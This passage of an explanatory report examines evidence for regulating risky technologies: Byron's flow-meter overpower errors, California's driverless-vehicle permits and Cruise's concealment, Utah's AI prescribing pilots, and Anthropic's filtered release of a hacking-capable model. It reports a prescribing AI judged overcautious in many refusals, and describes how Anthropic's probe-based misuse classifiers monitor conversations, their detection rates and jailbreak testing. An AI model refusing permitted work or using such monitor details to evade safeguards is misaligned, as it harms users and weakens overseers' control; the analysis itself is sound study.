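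That meter was also a Crossflow. When engineers measured the flow with a radioactive tracer, which does not rely on sound, they found that the main-pipe meter also read low and that the old venturis had been accurate. A second meter of the same type can have the same fault as the first. Kuczynski (2004), in *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow*, revised the worst cases to 2.62% above the licensed limit at Byron 1 and 1.88% at Byron 2. Braidwood 1 had also exceeded its limit, even though it had passed the main-pipe comparison in May 2003.

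Noise could not be the whole explanation, because the main-pipe meters had no noise. In April 2004 Exelon told its staff that the technical root cause was still unknown, according to Crane (2004), *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*.

### How serious was it?

No accident occurred, and an analysis at 102.62% power plus a further 2% for uncertainty still met every safety criterion. The NRC estimated that each extra 1% of power would make the fuel's metal casing 15°F hotter in an accident, so Byron's worst error would have added about 40°F. The NRC judged the safety significance low, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, classed the Byron 1 case as a "significant event", meaning one that could appreciably reduce safety or reliability.

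The NRC called the 2% margin unimportant because of other cautious assumptions in the accident analysis, so its judgment depends on those staying in place. In the 2001 upgrade that allowed about 5% more power, Exelon had moved the plants from Appendix K to a more realistic analysis, which the rules also permitted. Such an analysis gives up some of those cautious assumptions. Each reduction in margin can look harmless when people count on the others, so a regulator has to add the reductions up.

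### What the NRC did about the meter

In March 2004, 30 American reactors used Crossflow, 17 of them to recover lost power and 13 to support a higher licensed limit, according to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004*. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had received permission in January to go from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat. Before raising the power, its owner tested the meter and found that it might not be accurate enough. The plant never used the extra power, and in May the NRC restored the old limit at the owner's request, as Nuclear Engineering International reports.

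The NRC then re-examined both types of meter. It upheld the Caldon design in 2006, subject to a minor point about replacement parts. An internal note, *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), attributes excess power at six plants to Crossflow and concedes that the NRC's reviews in 2000 had not dealt adequately with how water flows through the pipes. In September 2007 the agency suspended its approval of Crossflow for new uses. Its *NRC Staff Position on Use of the Westinghouse Crossflow Ultrasonic Flow Meter* (2007) lists five weaknesses:

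- Westinghouse assumed that a calibration in the laboratory would hold in a working plant.
- It had not shown that users could detect noise and remove its effects.
- Plants did not regularly recalibrate the meter against an instrument traceable to a national standard.
- Nobody had defined the flows and pipe layouts for which the calibration was valid.
- The documents did not adequately describe how technicians actually installed and calibrated the meter.

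Existing users could keep using the meter, though the NRC expected them to check that their plants complied with their licences. A draft staff memo, *Recommended Action in Response to the NRC Staff Evaluation*, had proposed ordering them to stop until Westinghouse resolved the problems. The milder decision is defensible given the low risk, but it required less proof from reactors already using the meter than from new applicants, even though both lacked the same evidence.

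Plants that raise their power because of an ultrasonic meter already had one automatic safeguard. Rebstock explains that permission for the extra power lapses if the meter is out of service for longer than a set time, typically 48 or 72 hours. This reversal condition does not apply when the meter keeps running but gives wrong readings.

Engineers need independent measurements to catch a wrong flow reading. The WOG CROSSFLOW Task Force's *NRC UFM Public Meeting* (2004) proposed comparing the corrected flow with turbine pressure and efficiency, valve positions, cooling-water temperatures and the neutron detectors. The neutron detectors are the weakest of these checks because engineers calibrate them against the heat balance, so after the next calibration they share any error in the flow.

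The NRC later asked applicants to identify the guidance they would follow to keep a reactor within its licensed power. According to NS Energy, it approved power increases at Byron and Braidwood in February 2014, this time based on Caldon's design. Exelon had asked to raise each reactor's limit from 3,586.6 to 3,645 megawatts, or about 1.6%. At the new limit, a flow reading that is too low by less than 0.4% is enough to use up the rest of the original 2% margin.

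## Driverless cars and trucks in California

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless vehicles on the state's public roads. It earns wider permits by driving test miles and reporting what went wrong. The DMV therefore gets much of its evidence from the companies it regulates, as the NRC did from Exelon. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of one company, Cruise, partly because Cruise had not told it about the worst part of an accident. Companies could not get permits for heavy trucks until April 2026.

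### The three permits

The first permit covers testing with a safety driver. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a trained driver must sit behind the wheel, watch the road and be able to take over at once. Before testing on public roads, the company must test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble those roads. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The company may carry passengers during testing but may not charge them.

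The second permit lets the company test with nobody in the driver's seat. To apply, it must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver. Those miles must cover the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and hours the company designed the system for. The company also reports the past year's collisions, system failures and hard braking. If it later wants to test in a new area, it needs another 25,000 miles with a safety driver.

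The third permit, for deployment, lets the company offer the vehicles to the public. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires another 50,000 miles of testing, this time without a driver if the vehicles will operate without one. The company must also certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their domain.

A robotaxi company needs the DMV's permission to put its vehicles on the road and the California Public Utilities Commission's permission to carry passengers and charge them. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change the commission's requirements, according to a guide by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

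At every step, the 2026 rules require the company to describe its safety case, a term the DMV defines in much the same words as the British defence standard. The company must describe how its evidence supports the argument, but it does not have to submit all the evidence. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV may consult outside experts and ask the company for more, but it starts from the company's summary.

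### What remote staff can do

Once the safety driver leaves, the company must continuously monitor each vehicle's status and communication link, and must have a backup network. It must explain what the vehicle will do if the link fails and how it will stop safely. Within 30 seconds, emergency workers must be able to reach someone who knows the vehicle's situation. If officials tell a company to clear an area, it has two minutes to direct its vehicles away.

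Remote monitoring mostly helps with vehicles that are stuck or in the way. The rules distinguish remote drivers, who can steer and brake, from remote assistants, who only give the vehicle information or new instructions. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 44 feet every second, so a person who has to notice a danger on a screen and respond over a network will usually be too late to prevent a collision. Because remote monitoring does not replace the safety driver's main function of preventing collisions, the case for removing the driver depends on how well the system drives by itself.

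### How little 50,000 miles can prove

Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that a system's rate is below 60 per million. A system five times as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 40% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Miles with a safety driver are even weaker evidence, because the driver may prevent crashes the system would have had.

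California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The law firm contrasts this requirement with research suggesting that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, or even hundreds of billions.

The DMV's best reply is that the required miles are only a minimum, and that driving them also produces data on failures and hard braking, which are much more common than injuries. Aviation regulators also relied on common events, but they had a formula for estimating the rate of double engine shutdowns from the rate of single ones, whereas California's rules include no formula for estimating injuries from hard braking.

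### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 150 million of those were in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest were in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

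By that comparison, Waymo had about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer. It had three crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58, or 95% fewer. If we treat the human rates as exact, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 79% to 85% for the first reduction and 85% to 99% for the second. The reductions vary greatly by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
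|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's total. The figures do not separate crashes in which the Waymo hit another car from those in which another car hit it.

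Waymo uses methods from its peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer serious injury crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The results have therefore held up over nearly five times the distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines the mix of crash types across all companies that report driverless crashes to the federal government. It doesn't measure how often they crash, but its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's.

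### Is the human comparison fair?

Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward, assuming that 32% go unreported. The true share may differ from city to city. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The choice of city matters more. The human rate ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86. Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore due in large part to the high human rate there. Even if every city had Phoenix's human rate, Waymo's overall reduction would still be about 66%.

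The average human driver is a low standard for safety, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this problem by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The figures therefore show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, but not whether they are safer than careful ones.

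Critics also point out that Waymo's cars sometimes travel with nobody inside to get hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%. An airbag opens whether or not the car is empty. The comparison also leaves out freeways and does not adjust the human rates for the time of day.

Finally, the totals combine many versions of the software, so they could still look good after a bad update. This is less worrying for injuries because the fleet is so large. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, which at its usual injury rate means about ten injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled that number, the company would probably notice within a month or two.

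### Why deaths take longer to settle

American drivers have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If the human rate were 1 death per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is lower.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Distance needed without a case | Cases expected in 271.3 million miles at the human rate |
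|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 0.8 million miles | 1,023 |
| Serious injury or fatal crash | 0.21 | 14 million miles | 58 |
| Death | 0.01 | 300 million miles | 2.7 |

Injury crashes are 377 times as common as deaths at these rates, so a company must drive 377 times as far to answer the same question about deaths. A single death would raise the distance needed from 300 million miles to about 474 million, even if another driver caused it. The comparison is rough because the death rate covers all American roads, while the other two rates cover city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

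In the meantime, the company has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but simulations of human drivers' crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

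### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test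 with safety drivers.

Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Even on this more favourable account, the staff knew about the dragging, the most important fact, and did not point it out. In November 2024 the company admitted it had sent federal investigators a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

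### Why permission depends on honest reports

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the regulator hears about only some of the failures, just as it is when testers notice only some of them. Once the DMV knew that Cruise had left out the dragging, it had reason to doubt the company's earlier reports too, including those about accidents that nobody else had seen.

The permit system also gives companies a reason to hide accidents, because a bad report can cost them the permit. Suppose an honest report costs a company L, and concealment costs it P if the regulator finds out, which happens with probability c. Honesty is cheaper only if

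c × P > L, or equivalently P > L/c.

To deter concealment, a regulator that discovers a quarter of concealed accidents must make the penalty for hiding one more than four times as severe as the consequences of reporting it. A regulator can therefore encourage honesty by punishing concealment more severely, finding more of it, or reacting less harshly to an honest report.

Under the 2026 rules, the DMV may suspend a permit if a company fails to answer a request for information on time and in the manner specified. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the DMV a source of evidence besides the company. The DMV can also now respond to a problem by limiting a fleet's size, hours or area instead of suspending the whole permit, so an honest report may have less severe consequences for the company than it once did.

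Each vehicle must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the rule does not guarantee a record of what happens afterwards, which is when the dragging in the Cruise case occurred. The DMV can request later footage if the company has kept it.

### From disengagements to system failures

California used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time the autonomous mode switched off during testing, including when a safety driver took over as a precaution. People often compared companies by these counts, but a company could lower its count by choosing easier roads. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

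The DMV's new rules dropped the counts, which the agency said had given no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report cases where a driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. They had lobbied for this narrower measure, which gives them more discretion. For example, if a driver takes over because the car is about to make a bad turn, the company has to decide whether the system malfunctioned or just made a poor decision.

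The reports on hard braking leave less room for judgement because hard braking, like an engine shutdown, is easy to define and record. A company must report any braking by the system that cuts the vehicle's speed by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Hard braking can also be the right response when a child runs into the road, so a high count is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bad driving.

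### Reopening the road to trucks

Until 2026 California excluded driverless vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more from testing and deployment. In 2023 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to keep heavy driverless trucks off the state's roads, and the DMV began working on rules to allow them, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. The DMV proposed the rules on 25 April 2025, revised them twice after public comment and adopted them on 28 April 2026. It announced the change in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

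Trucks go through the same three stages as cars but need 500,000 miles at each one instead of 50,000. A higher threshold makes sense because a loaded truck can weigh twenty times as much as a car and do far more damage. But 500,000 miles without an injury crash would only show that the rate is below 6 per million miles, which is still above the human rate for cars on city streets.

The exclusion had prevented companies from collecting any evidence about heavy trucks on California's roads, while testing went ahead in Texas and elsewhere. The DMV lets a company count up to 400,000 miles from other states towards the 500,000 it needs for a driverless testing permit, if it files the same reports on them as it would in California. It must drive the other 100,000 in California, on the roads and in the conditions where it wants to operate.

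The DMV kept a narrower ban on the most dangerous or difficult loads. Driverless trucks may not carry bulk liquids, oversize loads or hazardous materials that require a warning placard. They also may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. Large driverless buses remain forbidden, but public bodies and universities may run small ones with up to 15 passengers.

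The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV over the truck rules in August 2026 (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Days later, the DMV gave the first truck testing permits to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). A bill in Congress, the SELF-DRIVE Act, could also put California's mileage requirements in doubt. As Sidley described it in May 2026, the bill would stop states from restricting driverless vehicles whose manufacturer has developed a safety case.

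The adopted rules did not give companies with experience elsewhere a faster route to driverless operation. By late September Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026). Its trucks need 100,000 miles in California before the company can apply to remove the driver, however many miles they have driven in other states.

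## AI systems that prescribe medicines in Utah

In Utah, physicians at first check every decision made by an AI system that prescribes medicines, and they check fewer as the system's patient count rises. California uses a similar method for self-driving cars, letting a company remove the safety driver after a set number of miles. In Utah, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and since 5 October 2026 Nolla Health's system has issued new prescriptions for acne.

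### How the state suspends its licensing rule

Only licensed professionals may prescribe in Utah. Most are physicians, though the legislature has also allowed some other professionals, such as nurse practitioners, to prescribe. Anyone else who prescribes is practising without a licence, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing can take action against them.

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an AI office that can arrange exceptions to the law for supervised trials. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office also needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry. For prescribing, that agency is the licensing division. The law does not change, but the division promises not to enforce it against a company that follows an agreed plan. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory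 relief program* reports that Doctronic's exceptions cover licensing, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, among other rules.

### Renewals of 192 common drugs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits what Doctronic's AI system may prescribe. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The system may renew prescriptions for any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew a prescription for a controlled substance.

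A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with a database of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If everything fits established guidelines, it renews the prescription. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

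For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The signed agreement requires reviews for only 250 patients in total in the first stage, little more than one for each drug on the list, so some drugs could leave that stage without a single reviewed renewal. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a guide by the law firm Dinsmore, both describe the stage as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would mean 2,250 reviews across the list's nine classes.

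### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the licensing division, learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

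The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer to the claim of immediate danger, but it did little to address the board's main concern about renewals that no physician approves.

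Doctronic argues that many renewals need little judgement. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the company's example of a patient who has taken the same blood pressure drug for two years with no changes, and who may go without it if the renewal is late. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy added in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that busy clinics often approve renewals with limited review and that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills without a prescriber. But the office conceded that these comparisons are limited, because a pharmacist may know the patient and missing medical records matter most in long-term illness.

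Evidence could answer the board's objection, because it concerns what would go unnoticed if prescriptions were renewed without a physician. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

### Doctronic's first results

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The cases in which physicians and the system disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

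Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months, released in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

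The 97% figure is biased in the system's favour. One physician's approval was enough for a case to count for the system, while a case counted against it only if two physicians in turn objected. Nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician approved, so the procedure could correct that physician's excessive caution but could not catch approvals that were too trusting. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

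The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it overly cautious in 31% of those they reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the system would probably also approve more bad renewals. Reviews collected before the change would then be weaker evidence about the system patients are using.

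Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. The pilot's 12-month term had started when the parties signed, more than two months before launch, though Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year.

### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's system both diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. A patient pays $4.99 a month, answers questions about their health and uploads photographs of their face in different lighting. The system grades the acne and chooses a treatment. It handles only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and any other drug requires a clinician.

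According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the second stage covers about 500 more patients, which would end it at about the 600th.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the day the system becomes available to patients. Nolla may do only what its safety plan describes, and every party must sign any change to the plan. The company may not sell patients' data or imply that the state endorses its product.

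The agreement also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm, which gives the company a stronger reason to look for its system's mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service had said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

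Some objections to the Nolla pilot go beyond safety checks. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, argues that such tools should not practise medicine autonomously, according to *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, a news summary reposted on a forum by Responsibility2nd (2026). If he objects on principle, no number of reviewed cases will change that. Evidence could address the concerns of Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania. Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts accept AI prescribing in principle but want standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years and pass examinations.

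### What 100 or 500 reviews can prove

If every review in the two pilots came out clean, the rule of three would give these limits.

| Reviews completed | Patients | Highest plausible rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, before prescriptions go out | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, both full-review stages | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, before renewals go out | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, both full-review stages | 1,250 | 0.24% |

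The first 100 patients are enough to reveal a major fault. If the system chose a seriously unsuitable treatment for one patient in 20, the chance of seeing no such error in 100 cases would be about 0.6%. Five hundred cases are also enough to show whether the system often misjudges severity or overlooks an allergy the patient has mentioned. But if Nolla went on to treat 10,000 people with an error rate of 0.6%, 60 of them would get a seriously wrong prescription.

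The first 500 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare reactions. If a cream causes a severe allergic reaction in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 5% chance that any of the 500 will have one. Redness is also harder to see on dark skin. If only 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin and none of them has a reaction, the true rate among patients with dark skin could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

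Nolla says that clinicians agree with its recommendations in more than 96% of cases, and Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, a much larger sample than 500. This evidence would be more persuasive if Nolla also published how serious the disagreements were, since 4% of 10,000 is 400 cases. Tests before the launch can't show whether patients will take usable photographs at home or follow the instructions.

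Sampling is a much weaker check than full review. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 0.5% contain a serious error, affecting five patients. Physicians who review 5% of the renewals have about a 22% chance of catching at least one of those errors that month, and reviewing 10% raises the chance to 39%.

### Errors the physician would share

If physicians notice only half of the serious errors, every limit in the table doubles, and there may be some errors they never notice. Doctronic's reviewers used the information the system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the system never asked about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new drug, the physician would probably approve the same mistake. Much the same problem occurred at Byron, where one ultrasonic meter seemed to confirm another.

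Medical records would provide a partly independent check. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected but not their kidney function or latest diagnosis. The AI office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's records or arrange a free telehealth visit, but decided to recommend only that the company encourage patients to accept one or the other. It feared that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. This keeps the service open to those patients, who may need it most, but nobody will check their records.

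Following up with patients can reveal errors that both the system and the physician missed. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, which should catch irritated skin or a treatment that isn't working. Doctronic has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but it may never learn about a patient who ends up in hospital and doesn't tell the company.

### Why the drug list matters as much as the count

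A wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation or do nothing, and the patient can stop using it. The acne pill isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, but Nolla's system cannot prescribe it. The list limits the damage from errors reviewers miss, including errors nobody anticipated.

It also reduces the number of reviews that a regulator needs. Let s be the chance that an error causes serious harm, and h the highest risk of serious harm per patient that the regulator will accept. After n clean reviews the error rate is at most about 3/n, so the risk is acceptable if

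(3/n) × s ≤ h, or equivalently n ≥ 3s/h.

Suppose the regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious harm. If one wrong acne cream in 100 causes serious harm, 300 reviews with no errors are enough. If one wrong decision in five about a blood thinner causes serious harm, the regulator needs 6,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show how 500 reviews could be enough for Nolla while 1,250 would be far too few for the riskiest drugs on Doctronic's list.

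When the AI office decided not to require medical records, it argued that Doctronic's list already left out the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memorandum uses to show why kidney tests are useful. It also included flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, which the office proposed to remove after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. For two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, the office proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, up-to-date laboratory results and regular visits to a physician. These changes are sensible, but they show that the original list was too broad to support the office's argument.

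A narrow list also helps against deliberate misuse. Outside testers found that Doctronic's system was vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, and noted that hard limits keep the system from dispensing controlled substances, the drugs that manipulators would most likely want.

### Who decides that a stage has gone well

Doctronic reports every month on how many requests its system approved and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints or harm to patients. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure these rates at each stage but sets no minimum for moving to the next. The state's letter to the medical board requires "consistent safety" but doesn't give a number either. The FAA, by contrast, told manufacturers how many engine shutdowns it would tolerate for each length of diversion.

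The AI office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but no finding specified in advance would oblige the state to stop the trial. If the company breaks its obligations and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the breach, the agreement lapses and the licensing division can enforce the law again. Boyd, the AI office's director, told KSL that Nolla also reports monthly on the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed.

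Both companies want to prescribe more. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Nolla is exploring birth control. Fadul would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. A clean record with acne creams would be almost no evidence that an AI can safely prescribe birth control pills, some of which can cause blood clots, so the state would have to restart the count and probably require a much higher number.

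## Anthropic's release of a model class it had first withheld

Doctronic and Nolla need the agreement of Utah's AI office before their systems can prescribe more. By contrast, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, decided largely for itself in 2026 who could use a model with exceptional hacking skills. It limited the model to selected partners in April and released a filtered version to the public in June. In November it disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters were not yet good enough for them.

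### From selected partners to the public

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such a model can help defenders find and fix flaws, but it can also help criminals break in. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but first needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to test the safeguards on a less dangerous model.

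Better monitoring can end this kind of exclusion. Most people who want help with software mean no harm, but Anthropic had no reliable way to stop the few who intend harm.

SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that about 200 organisations had access by early June. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Vetted users got the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

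### What the classifiers read

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes how the filter for hacking works. A detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation. If the probe detects something suspicious, a separate AI model trained to recognise misuse checks the conversation. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation.

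Anthropic trained the second detector on examples of harmful exchanges, including attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model takes many steps on its own, because those are the most useful for large-scale attacks. Other classifiers screen for dangerous biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and work on building frontier AI models.

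When a request is flagged in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user is told about the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to take over.

In one test, the model tried to build working attacks from known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%, though nobody was trying to evade them. The flag came after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300. A user may be able to keep some of the work done before the flag, so the detection rate alone does not show how much protection the safeguards give.

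### Who pays for the false alarms

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In a million sessions, that could mean almost 50,000 alarms, nearly all of them false if harmful sessions are rare. The system responds to alarms automatically, which human reviewers could not do at that volume, and most people still get an answer from a capable model. Because a false alarm inconveniences the user so little, Anthropic can tolerate many more of them than a service that simply refuses.

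Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and explains that the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who finds a minor way round the filter will therefore often get only something harmless that the filter blocked as a precaution.

As with clozapine's blood-count thresholds, the errors affected some groups more than others, which an average doesn't show. Security researchers had the most trouble. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to security, even a request to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche, another specialist, found that just asking for secure code triggered the filter.

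Biologists lost more, because Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. In those subjects, the classifier selected requests by topic rather than by how dangerous they were. Anthropic later retrained it to flag far fewer harmless questions while still blocking research that could be used for both good and harm.

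Business customers also have less privacy, because Anthropic now keeps their conversations with these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

### What the testers found

Before the release, Anthropic invited people to look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. It worried most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all hacking tasks at once.

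| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
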